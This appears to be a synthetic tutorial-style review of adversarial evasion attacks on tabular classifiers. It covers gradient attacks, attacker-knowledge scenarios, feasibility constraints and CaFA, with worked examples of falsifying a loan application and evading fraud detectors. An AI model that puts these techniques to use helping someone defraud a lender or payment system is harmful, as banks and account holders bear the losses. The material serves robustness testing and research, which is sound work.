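# Adversarial attacks on tabular data classifiers when the attacker knows only part of the system

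## Tabular classifiers and evasion attacks

Tabular data are records in rows and columns. Each row describes one case, such as a loan application, a card payment or a network connection, and each column holds one feature. A numeric feature, such as income, has values that can be ordered and subtracted. A categorical feature, such as housing status, takes values from a fixed list with no arithmetic between them, and programmers often give each value its own column of zeros and ones. A binary classifier is a model that sorts rows into two classes, for example borrowers who will default and borrowers who will repay. Finance, healthcare and computer security rely on such models, and some of the people whose data the models classify would like a different result.

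Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, give the example of a bank customer who would be refused a loan and enters false information to get it. In an invented version of this example, the applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, asks for 12,000 euros, already owes 5,000 euros and rents a home. He will default if the bank lends him the money. The bank rescales every number to lie between 0 and 1 and gives each feature a weight learned from past loans.

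| Feature (range) | On the form | Rescaled | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (0 to 8,000 euros) | 2,400 | 0.30 | −4.0 | −1.2 |
| Amount requested (0 to 40,000 euros) | 12,000 | 0.30 | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Existing debt (0 to 20,000 euros) | 5,000 | 0.25 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Housing (rents = 1, owns = 0) | rents | 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

### From a row to a decision

Logistic regression, the simplest of the common methods, adds up the contributions and a constant, here −0.5, which gives 0.1. It then passes the sum *z* through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The bank reads the resulting score, here 0.52, as the probability of default and compares it with a threshold to make a decision. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.40, this applicant gets no loan. The rows whose score equals the threshold form the decision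 boundary, and an attacker has to move a row across it.

The threshold is a business choice and need not be 0.5. Fraud teams usually set it far lower, because frauds are rare in the training data and so models give nearly every transaction a low risk score (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*).

In a tree ensemble, each tree instead applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features ("is income below 2,500?") until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble adds the leaf values of all its trees and compares the sum with a threshold (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*). Gradient-boosted trees, which libraries such as XGBoost implement, put the sum through a sigmoid to get a probability (*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, 2024). In an ensemble of two trees, for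 example, one might contribute +0.4 if income is below 2,500 euros and −0.3 otherwise, and the other −0.6 if the amount requested is below 10,000 euros and −0.2 otherwise. The applicant's sum is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and his score is 0.55.

Neural networks, like logistic regression, start with weighted sums. They compute many of these at once, apply a non-linear function to each, and feed the results into further sums, the last of which produces the score. The non-linear functions allow the decision boundary to curve. Tabular foundation models, a newer family, are pretrained on large collections of data and predict new rows from labelled example rows supplied alongside them. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts this with XGBoost, which learns its parameters from scratch on one fixed training set.

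### Evasion, and which errors pay

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that the classifier under attack, called the target, misclassifies it. A poisoning attack instead tampers with the training data. The changed row is an adversarial example if the target classified the original row correctly but gets the changed one wrong. In loan approval, for example, it could be an altered application that leads the bank to lend to an applicant who will default.

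Work on images separates untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, from targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular label. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that the two coincide for a binary classifier, since lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other. If a bank's binary classifier should reject a loan applicant, the only possible error is the approval he wants. With a third outcome, such as referral to a loan officer, an attack could cause an error without getting him the loan.

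Across a set of rows, a classifier can make two kinds of error, and usually only one benefits an attacker. A fraudster gains when a fraud passes as genuine, but not when a genuine payment sets off an alarm, so Cartella and colleagues attacked only frauds that the model had caught. A test report that combines both errors into one success rate can therefore mislead readers. If a tester attacks 100 frauds and 100 genuine payments, and flips 10 of the frauds and 90 of the genuine payments, the overall success rate is 50%, but only 10% of the frauds got through. Rosenberg and colleagues describe one exception, in which attackers want a network monitor to raise false alarms because it will then block legitimate traffic.

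### Following the gradient

If the model's score varies smoothly with the features, an attacker can use a gradient to decide how to change them. Attackers usually take the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The gradient has one entry per feature, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. To raise the loss, the attacker increases features with positive entries and decreases those with negative entries.

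Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step while keeping the row within an allowed distance of the original. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original row, $x^t$ the row after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient $\nabla_x L$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any row outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed row. The attack's name includes "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Taking a single step as large as the total allowed change gives an older attack, the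 fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Suppose the loan applicant can change each of the three numeric features by at most 0.06 on the rescaled range, in steps of 0.025, and leaves housing unchanged. Following the signs, he raises his income and lowers the requested amount and his debts. The score falls from 0.52 to 0.47 after one step and to 0.41 after two. A third full step would bring each change to 0.075, so the projection reduces it to 0.06. The score is then 0.39, and the bank lends. The form now shows an income of 2,880 euros, a requested amount of 9,600 euros and debts of 3,800 euros.

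Two parts of this example have caused trouble in real tests: the stopping rule and the definition of a wrong decision. Cartella and colleagues found that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used attack library, treated 0.5 as the threshold, so its attacks stopped too soon. On the loan, it would have stopped after one step, at 0.47, and returned a form that the bank still refuses. Their results were poor until they gave the attacks the actual threshold. The definition of a wrong decision is a problem because asking for a smaller loan is an honest change and might lower the real risk; the example stipulates that the man defaults anyway. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, do not require the true class to stay the same. They count an attack as a valid threat if the attacker reaches his goal with a possible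 row at a cost he can afford. This is reasonable for a fraud team that counts losses, but it blurs the distinction between fooling a classifier and meeting its criteria honestly.

Gradient-based attacks do not work directly on trees. In the two-tree example, raising the stated income from 2,400 to 2,499 euros does not change the score, but at 2,500 it drops from 0.55 to 0.38. The gradient is zero wherever the score is flat and undefined where it jumps, so the attacker cannot use it to decide which way to change the input. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, give this as the reason most efficient attacks do not apply to tree ensembles.

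Tree ensembles can be evaded even though they have no useful gradient. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an evading row for a tree ensemble is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They then wrote the problem as an integer program and used a standard solver to find the smallest possible change for real models. On a handwritten-digit task, the tree ensembles were more brittle than every other model they compared, including a neural network. Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact solver with a greedy search between neighbouring leaves and reported speed-ups of up to thousands of times. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) creates a gradient by replacing each yes-or-no split with a sigmoid, then runs gradient descent on the smoothed copy. All three methods need access to the trees themselves. An attacker without that access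 can query the target, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) does with tree models for security data, or train a smoother model, attack it, and hope that the attack also works on the target.

### Why image attacks need rebuilding

Projected gradient descent (PGD) was developed on images, where every feature is a pixel, all pixels share one scale, and an attacker can change any of them and still have a valid image. Loan applications are more constrained. If the applicant let PGD change the housing column, it would move the 1 that marks him as renting to 0.94, but only 0 and 1 are valid. If the bank also stored the ratio of debt to income, PGD would change that column separately, and the ratio would no longer match the applicant's debt and income. The bank may also record his age, which he cannot change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et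 al., 2025), a review of 53 studies, lists the same obstacles: mixed feature types, rules that relate features to each other, and features that must stay fixed.

Numerical distance, the usual measure of a small change, fails for tabular data. On images, a bound on this distance is used as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Kireev and colleagues question what imperceptibility could mean for a payment, where the change might be from 200 to 201 dollars or from an Android device to an iPhone. Because it hardly matters whether a change is visible if it lets a fraudster get 2,000 dollars through in place of 200, they propose bounding what the change costs the attacker. Ballet and colleagues keep imperceptibility as the criterion but redefine it, giving more weight to changes in features that an expert would be likely to check.

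Attacks designed for images can also change the decisions of tabular classifiers. On four public credit datasets, Ballet and colleagues found that DeepFool, a gradient attack designed for images, changed a neural network's decision almost every time, while FGSM did so between 0 and 59% of the time. But they had dropped the unordered categorical features, treated whole numbers as continuous, and checked only that each value stayed within its natural range, so some of the rows counted as successes may be ones that no bank would ever receive. An attack's settings can also affect its results. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* attributes a puzzling result on security data, where PGD did worse than its own one-step version, to the attack's settings on rescaled columns. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) argues that the rules of a table do not make its classifier safer, and reports that models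 of mixed-type data remain as easy to fool as image models even when the attack preserves the data's consistency.

### How much the attacker can see

The applicant who ran PGD knew the bank's weights, but few applicants do. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) distinguished between attackers with perfect and limited knowledge, and later work builds on this distinction. Both attackers know the features and the type of classifier, but only the perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the trained model. The limited-knowledge attacker has neither the model nor its training data, so he collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, and runs the gradient attack on the surrogate.

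Biggio and colleagues tested attackers with perfect and limited knowledge against detectors of malicious PDF files. Each file was represented as a row of about 100 keyword counts, which made the problem tabular, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. With perfect knowledge, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, which classifies by a weighted sum, much like logistic regression. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, and did only slightly worse. However, this attacker still knew a lot about the target. The 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data, their labels came from the target itself, and the attacker knew which learning method to copy. Biggio and colleagues left decision trees to future work.

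Security researchers usually classify an attacker's access to a model as white-box, grey-box or black-box. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals, including its learned parameters. With black-box access, the attacker sees none of these and can at most submit rows and read the outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) matches perfect knowledge to white-box access, limited knowledge to grey-box and zero knowledge to black-box. Other works define the categories differently, including the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

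| What the attacker has | One name for it | Another name for it |
|---|---|---|
| The target's probabilities, but not its internals | Grey-box (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Black-box (Kireev and colleagues) |
| A surrogate trained on similar data | Grey-box (Biggio and Roli) | Black-box (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
| The model and its training data, but not the defence around it | Grey-box (*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*) | White-box (Rosenberg and colleagues) |

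Two papers can both report a "black-box" success rate even though they tested attackers of quite different strength. Suya and Hong (2023), in *SoK*, found the same inconsistency in work on image classifiers. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, had already asked researchers who study black-box attacks to state exactly how much access the attacker has.

Biggio and Roli observe that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows what task the classifier performs and has some idea of which features it uses, since otherwise he could not choose a change that affects the result. A loan applicant knows more than this because he has filled in the application form and seen what information it requests.

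## Stating what the attacker knows

A label such as "black-box" leaves readers guessing, so a test report should list what its attacker has and what he lacks. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe an attacker by his goal, his knowledge and his capability, which is the set of changes he can make to the data. They split knowledge into four parts:

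$$\kappa = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, \mathbf{w})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature set, meaning the columns the model reads. The learning method $f$ includes the objective that training minimises. Training produces the parameters $\mathbf{w}$, such as the weights in the bank's logistic regression or the splits and leaf values of a tree ensemble.

A hat over a letter marks a part that the attacker can only approximate. A white-box attacker knows all four parts exactly. The black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$. He knows exactly which features the target uses, but he works from a surrogate trained on similar data and cannot query the target. The limited-knowledge attacker whom Biggio and colleagues ran against PDF detectors has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$.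 The notation does not show that the target labelled this attacker's data.

An attacker can know one part of a system without knowing another. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) mentions an attacker who knows a model's structure but not its weights, and another who has seen some of the training data but does not know which model the bank uses. Both are "grey-box", though they would need different attacks.

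### What tabular systems add

Demontis and colleagues assume that their black-box attacker knows the feature set. For images, this means only knowing that the features are pixels, but for tabular data it can give the attacker much more information. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies may keep their feature engineering secret, and that in credit scoring the customer influences some features while the lender derives many others before the row reaches the model.

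Fraud detectors rely heavily on such derived columns. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) shows a record with a purchase of 78 euros and a total of 56 euros for spending over the previous 30 days, the sum of two earlier purchases. A thief using this account chooses the purchase amount but not the 30-day total, which he knows only if he has seen the account's history.

A computed column makes the effect of an attacker's changes harder to predict, although he can still submit a row. Suppose the invented bank divides debt by monthly income. The altered form from the earlier attack lowers that ratio from 2.1 to 1.3, and if the model gives the ratio weight, the score drops further than a surrogate without that column would predict. If the bank also computes the gap between the stated income and the salary payments it can see, the change in that column counts against the applicant,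 and the surrogate does not account for this either.

The rules between features need a separate entry. In loan data, for example, the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. In the kind of system Simonetto and colleagues consider, a monitor checks each row, quarantines any that breaks a rule, and returns a rejection. The attacker sees the same refusal that a high risk score would produce, so he cannot tell whether the model scored the row as high risk or the monitor blocked it first.

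The attacker's knowledge also depends on the kind and number of answers he gets from the model. With score access he sees a probability, so he can tell whether a change helped even when the decision stayed the same. With label-only access he sees only the decision. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that rate limits and monitoring for suspicious query patterns restrict how often an attacker can query the model. The decision threshold should be stated separately, because the bank sets it by hand and it is not one of the learned parameters.

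### One attacker, written down

The table below describes a hypothetical attacker, a loan applicant who has found a public dataset from another lender and can apply once a month.

| Item | What the applicant has |
|---|---|
| Training data | None of the bank's; 40,000 past loans, with outcomes, from another lender |
| Feature set | The four fields on the form; he suspects there are others |
| Learning method | Unknown |
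| Learned parameters | Unknown |
| Decision threshold | Unknown |
| Rules between features | The limits printed on the form; none of the bank's internal checks |
| Features computed internally | He guesses at a ratio of debt to income |
| Kind of answer | Approved or refused, with no score and no reason |
| Number of answers | One a month |
| Features he can change | Stated income, amount requested, stated debt |

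The last line belongs under capability in the scheme of Demontis and colleagues, but keeping it on the same page is convenient. In their notation this attacker is $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$, with a hat on every letter, which makes him weaker than their black-box attacker. But he gets twelve decisions a year from the target, while their attacker gets none.

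Writing the items out also exposes assumptions that a tester might otherwise make by accident. If the tester trains the surrogate on the bank's own columns, he assumes the applicant knows $\mathcal{X}$. If he stops the attack as soon as the score passes 0.40, he assumes the applicant knows the threshold and has score access.

### Ten scenarios

Simonetto and colleagues based an experiment on this kind of description. They defined five levels of access to the target and its data, and split each by whether the attacker knows the domain's rules.

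| Access to the target | Data | Knows the rules | Does not know them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, loss and gradients | Full training and test sets | A1 | A2 |
| Answers to queries | Full training and test sets | B1 | B2 |
| None | Full training set | C1 | C2 |
| None | Part of the training set, such as 10% | D1 | D2 |
| None | Other data from the same distribution | E1 | E2 |

Most published tests use scenario A1, and E2 is the easiest for the defender. The loan applicant comes closest to E, which Simonetto and colleagues suggest can represent using one bank's public dataset to attack another bank. He does not fit it exactly, because another lender's customers may differ from the bank's, he knows only some of the rules, and E assumes the attacker gets no answers from the target.

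Anyone who reuses the grid should also define what "does not know the rules" means. Simonetto and colleagues assume when defining the scenarios that an attacker with data knows each column's range and type, but when they present the results, they list the ranges among the things the uninformed attacker lacks.

The experiments covered three neural networks designed for tabular data (TabTransformer, RLN and VIME) and three public datasets. The first dataset holds about 1.2 million loans from the American lender Lending Club, with 10 rules relating its features. The second holds 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing, with 14 rules. The third holds about 198,000 records of network traffic, under 1% of them from botnets, with 360 rules. The attacker always tried to make the model accept a bad loan, a phishing address or a botnet record.

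Every attack could move a row at most 0.5 from the original in Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On the invented bank's scale from 0 to 1, this would let the applicant change each of his three features by 0.29, which would raise his stated income from 2,400 to about 4,700 euros. A change of 0.29 is almost five times what he needed per feature to get his loan in the earlier example.

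Simonetto and colleagues report robust accuracy, the share of attacked rows that the target still classifies correctly. They counted an attack as failed if the row it produced broke a rule. Their main attack, CAA, runs fast gradient attacks first, then a slower evolutionary search, MOEVA, on the rows where those fail. In scenarios C to E, the attacker crafted rows on a surrogate with a different architecture from the target's.

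### What each loss of knowledge cost the attacker

The figures below are average robust accuracies in percent for models with ordinary training, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks. They date from 2023 and cover neither tree ensembles nor tabular foundation models.

| Data and target | No attack | A1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | A2 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.1 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 30.9 | 23.1 | 54.2 | 68.0 |
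| Loans, TabTransformer | 70.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 20.0 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Loans, VIME | 66.6 | 6.6 | 28.2 | 36.6 | 28.9 | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 | 12.3 | 39.7 | 53.3 | 51.8 | 22.4 | 53.0 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 8.8 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 40.5 | 13.1 | 44.4 |
| Phishing, VIME | 92.5 | 49.2 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 86.1 | 49.9 | 85.3 |
| Botnets, RLN | 97.8 | 94.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 97.8 |
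| Botnets, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Botnets, VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 95.1 |

**Model access.** When the attacker lost all access to the target (A1 to C1), accuracy under attack rose in every case where the full-knowledge attack had worked, but by very different amounts. On loans, the attack still made the target misclassify most of the rows it had originally classified correctly. On phishing addresses, VIME's accuracy under attack rose from 49.2% to 84.0%, close to its accuracy without any attack. Results also varied widely with the choice of surrogate, which the averages don't show. For RLN on phishing addresses, individual runs of C1 left between 16.9% and 63.0% of rows correctly classified.

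On loans, an attacker who could query the target but lacked its weights did almost as well as one with full access against two of the three models. In scenario B1, with 10,000 queries for each attacked row, the attack cut robust accuracy to 0.6% for RLN and 15.0% for TabTransformer, compared with 0.1% and 13.5% with full access. It did clearly worse against VIME, where robust accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 6.6% with full access. Using more than 10,000 queries did not help on loans but helped a great deal on the other datasets. For RLN on phishing addresses, robust accuracy was 61.2% after 2,500 queries, 23.6% after 10,000 and 13.4% after 40,000. For RLN on botnet traffic, it was 96.4%, 94.0% and 1.0% at the same query counts.

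These results apply to a stronger attacker than the one scenario B describes. Simonetto and colleagues define B as a scenario in which the attacker collects the model's binary output, but MOEVA, the attack they run in it, uses the model's probabilities. B1 therefore does not estimate how well an attacker would do after seeing only "approved" or "refused". The loan applicant could not use MOEVA anyway, because at one application a month, even the smallest of these budgets would take him 208 years.

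**Training data.** Simonetto and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need the target's training data, and the loan results support them. The targets still classified 18.5 to 28.2% of loans correctly when the attacker had the full training set, and 20.0 to 28.9% when the attacker had other data from the same distribution. On both loans and phishing addresses, attacks using fresh data (E1) were more effective than those using a tenth of the real training set (D1) for all three targets. This may be because the amount of data matters more than whether the target was trained on the same rows. The experiment does not show how well data from a different lender would work, because the attacker's data and the target's came from the same distribution.

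No transfer attack succeeded on the botnet data. The failures against VIME may be due more to the surrogates than to VIME itself. Those attacks used RLN and TabTransformer as surrogates. CAA had found few or no adversarial examples against these two architectures even with full access, so there was probably little to transfer.

**Domain knowledge.** Knowing the rules had the largest single effect in the loan data. Without the training set, an attacker who knew the rules cut RLN from 68.1% to 23.1%, while one who didn't know them cut it only to 68.0%. Even with the model's weights, an attacker who didn't know the rules cut RLN only to 54.2%. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the attacker "absolutely needs domain knowledge" and extend this to all three datasets, but their phishing results contradict it. E1 and E2 differ by less than four points for every target in the phishing data, and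 the attacker who ignored the rules did slightly better against VIME.

The type of rule may explain the difference. Several of the loan rules are equalities that require one column to match a value calculated from others, so almost any isolated change breaks them. The phishing rules are inequalities and if-then conditions, such as the hostname being no longer than the whole address, and a changed row will often still satisfy them.

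For the same reason, the loan result may overstate how well an attacker's ignorance protects a lender. The uninformed attacker in the experiment writes values directly into the feature row and gets the computed columns wrong. A real applicant fills in a form, and if the lender calculates a column from that form, the applicant cannot get it wrong, however little he knows about the system.

### What researchers assume and what fraudsters have

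In a systematic review, Dyrmishi and colleagues counted the assumptions behind 61 attacks from 53 studies they found in early 2025. Researchers designed 32 of the attacks for black-box access, 23 for white-box and 6 for grey-box. The review included only studies that propose a new attack, so the counts cover attack designers' assumptions and exclude benchmarks and work on defences.

The black-box majority is less realistic than it looks, because most of these attacks query the target. The review's tables list 24 that do and only 7 that rely on transfer from a surrogate. Many designers therefore assume an attacker who can query the model instead of one who can read its weights, often without saying how many queries the attacker can make. The review names only four studies that report query counts. Only 15 of the 53 studies measured whether their adversarial examples transfer to another model,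 and 5 more mentioned transfer as important.

Knowledge of the rules gets less attention than model access, though it made more difference on the loan data. In 14 studies, the researchers wrote the rules by hand from their own domain knowledge, which in effect gives the attacker an expert's knowledge. In five, they extracted the rules automatically from data. Automatic extraction suits a partial-knowledge test better, since an attacker with a surrogate dataset could do the same.

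Fraud research gives some idea of which assumptions are plausible. According to Lunghi and colleagues, who include a researcher from the payments company Worldline, the training data of fraud detectors is generally not available online. Banks also keep updating their models as customers' habits change, so what an attacker learns about the parameters can go out of date. Lunghi and colleagues describe a hypothetical fraudster who compromises many cards and makes payments with them to find out what the detector accepts. Each query is a payment that may get a card blocked, so the fraudster loses some of the cards along the way.

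Doytshman and colleagues simulated a more patient criminal. He uses a banking Trojan, a program that steals login details, to watch a number of accounts, and he trains a surrogate on the transactions he sees there. They tested this on more than three million transactions from a real e-commerce platform and reported that between 92 and 98% of the attack's fraudulent transactions went undetected. The simulation favors the attacker in one respect, because the surrogate and the target share the same design, a neural network that flags sequences of payments it cannot reconstruct well. In the four-part description, this means the attacker has $f$.

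He also has knowledge of the victims, which the four parts do not cover. Doytshman and colleagues trained a second model to predict which accounts the detector protects badly. Choosing victims this way raised the success rate by 58% when the attacker inserted payments at random, and by 19% when he used the adversarial attack. Robustness tests usually fix the starting rows and measure how many the attacker can flip. A fraudster can choose which accounts to attack, so an average over all accounts may understate his chances.

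Doytshman and colleagues also report an earlier bank fraud study by Carminati and colleagues, in which a simulated attacker had a set of old transactions and could make payments from the victim's account. The attacker evaded the target 60 to 100% of the time. These experiments show what a fraudster with a surrogate could achieve, but none documents a real fraudster using one. In the position paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers tend to use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given more elaborate attacks low priority. If they are right, a fraud model's most likely attacker is someone who splits a payment or tries another card, though a surrogate-based attack is still a possibility to prepare for.

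### Testing with full knowledge

Testers still run full-knowledge attacks, with good reason. An attacker who knows everything can ignore some of it, so the best full-knowledge attack does at least as well as the best attack with less knowledge, provided both can make the same changes. Demontis and colleagues therefore treat white-box testing as a worst-case evaluation that gives an empirical upper bound on the damage. Testers also don't have to guess what might leak. A former employee may know the feature list, for example, and a bank whose tests assumed the list was secret would have to test again.

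The argument applies to the best possible attack, but a tester sees only the results of the attacks he runs. On botnet traffic, both gradient attacks used by Simonetto and colleagues had full access to VIME but caused no additional errors, leaving its robust accuracy at 95.1%. MOEVA, which uses only the model's output probabilities, reduced it to 40.8%. A tester who used only gradient attacks would have reported that the model was very robust. The gap was larger for RLN on the same data, where the whole CAA attack with full access left robust accuracy at 94.0%, while the attacker with only query access and 40,000 queries reduced it to 1.0%. High robust accuracy under full knowledge is reassuring only if several different attacks with generous budgets have failed.

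A low score can make a model look weaker than it would be against a less informed attacker. VIME correctly classified only about half of the phishing addresses under full knowledge, but 86.1% against the attacker with a surrogate and similar data. The ranking of the models can also change. On loans, TabTransformer was the most robust of the three targets under A1 and the least robust under E1. Part of that reversal may come from the surrogates, since each target faced surrogates built on the other two architectures, but a bank that chose its model from the A1 results alone would have picked the one that did worst against an attacker resembling its own applicants. Lunghi and colleagues add that defences tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary cases, so a bank that protects itself against an attacker it will never meet may lose more to everyday errors than it saves.

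## Defining which changes to a row are possible

An altered row threatens the bank only if the bank could receive it. Before running an attack, a tester must therefore specify which rows are feasible, meaning that they obey every rule real records obey, and which of those the attacker can reach from the starting row. There are four kinds of rules.

| Kind | What it settles | Example from a loan application |
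|---|---|---|
| Mutability | Which features the attacker can change | He can change his stated income but not his age |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest value of a feature | The amount requested lies between 0 and 40,000 euros |
| Type | What sort of value a feature takes | The number of accounts is whole; housing takes exactly one value from a list |
| Relation | How the features of one row must agree | Open accounts are at most total accounts |

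Whether a feature is mutable depends mostly on who supplies its value. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) assume that a borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records or a platform's internal features. Some features are mutable in only one direction. In the PDF attacks that Biggio and colleagues studied, for example, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them.

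Attacks built for images badly break even simple-looking type rules. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the target's decisions, on network records in which each possible connection state has its own 0-or-1 column. The attack put values as high as 247,739 into those columns.

An attack can obey mutability, bounds and type rules one column at a time, by leaving a column unchanged, clipping its value to the allowed range or rounding it. Relations between columns are harder to satisfy, because changing one column can make the value in another invalid.

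### Turning a relation into a penalty

A plain check of a relation gives a yes or a no. An attack needs to know how far a row is from satisfying the relation, so that it can close the gap. A penalty function supplies that number: it is zero when the row satisfies the relation and grows with the size of the violation. For the rule about accounts, it is

$$g(x) = \max(0,\; x_{\text{open}} - x_{\text{total}})$$

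Suppose an applicant has 10 accounts, 8 of them open. The difference is −2, so the penalty is 0. If an attack raises open accounts to 12 and leaves the total at 10, the penalty is 2 and the row is invalid. The attack could bring the penalty back to 0 by lowering open accounts to 10 or raising the total to 12. A borrower can't make either change on a form, because both numbers come from a credit bureau. Once the tester marks both columns as immutable, no attack can push open accounts above the total.

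The penalty for an equality is the absolute difference between its two sides. If a row must satisfy two relations, its penalty is the sum of their penalties, and if it must satisfy only one of them, its penalty is the smaller of the two. The rule "if A then B" holds whenever A is false or B is true, so its penalty is the smaller of the penalties for those two conditions.

The loan data that Zeng and colleagues use contain an equality that ties the monthly instalment to the amount, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

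$$\text{instalment} = \text{amount} \times \frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

A loan of 12,000 euros over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 398.57 euros. If the attack lowers the amount to 9,600 euros but leaves the instalment unchanged, the formula gives 318.86, so the penalty is the difference, 79.71. This penalty is in euros and the earlier one was in accounts, so if a tester adds them without rescaling, the instalment penalty will far outweigh the other. Equality rules also need a tolerance, because the exact instalment on 12,000 euros is 398.5717 and the bank's own rounded record would otherwise be invalid.

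The simplest way to use penalties is to multiply them by a weight and subtract them from the loss that the attack tries to raise. This pushes the attack towards valid rows but does not guarantee that it reaches one. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, ran an earlier attack of this kind, C-PGD, with a weight of 0.1 on three datasets. It fooled a neural network on more than 99% of rows, but only 3.4 to 25.4% of rows both fooled the network and satisfied the rules. They let the attack take large steps and set almost no limit on the size of a change, which may have made valid rows harder to reach.

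### Rules from experts and rules from data

The instalment formula is public, but most datasets come without a list of the relations between their columns. An expert can write one. Two earlier researchers wrote four rules for a bank marketing dataset, which records whether customers took up an offer. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote five by hand for a phishing dataset, including the rule that a web address contains fewer digits than characters.

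Experts can mistake a common pattern in the data for a rule. One of the four bank rules is that every student is single and at most 35 years old. In the dataset, 99.8% of rows satisfy this rule, most of them because the customer is not a student. But a married 40-year-old student can still open an account, and a test that treats her record as impossible will miss any attack that produces it.

Mining the rules from data saves the expert's time and works in domains the tester does not know. Ben-Tov and colleagues borrow a tool from database research, the denial constraint, which lists conditions that cannot all hold together for a pair of rows. With $a$ for the amount, $r$ for the rate, $t$ for the term, $m$ for the instalment and primes for the second row, an example for loans would be

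$$\neg\,(a < a' \,\wedge\, r = r' \,\wedge\, t = t' \,\wedge\, m \ge m')$$

If two loans have the same rate and term, the smaller loan has the smaller instalment. The altered application for 9,600 euros with an instalment of 398.57 breaks this constraint when compared with a genuine loan of 12,000 euros on the same terms. Mining can find such a pattern without anyone supplying the formula.

Ben-Tov and colleagues kept the mining fast by comparing each column only with the same column in the other row. Constraints of this form can only approximate the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, by excluding particular cases such as a row with more than 10 open accounts and a total of 10 or less.

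### CaFA: mine, perturb, project

CaFA is a three-stage attack on neural networks whose internals the attacker can see. In the first stage, it mines denial constraints from the training data and keeps those that at most 1% of the data violate, so that a few faulty records do not eliminate a useful constraint. It then ranks the constraints by brevity, how much of the data supports them, and how rarely the data violate them. Most of the experiments use the top 5,000 constraints, each tied to one comparison row from the training data.

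The second stage, TabPGD, adapts projected gradient descent to tables with both numeric and categorical columns. It scales each step to the range of the column, rounds whole-number features, and picks the category whose column has the largest accumulated gradient so far. No ordered feature may move by more than a thirtieth of its range, which would be 267 euros of income on the invented loan form. An optional addition keeps the number of changed features small. After each run, it freezes the feature that contributed least to the attack and runs TabPGD again on the rest.

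The third stage repairs the relations. A solver frees a few features, holds the rest of the row fixed and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. CaFA frees as few features as possible, up to half of them, because each repaired feature may undo the misclassification.

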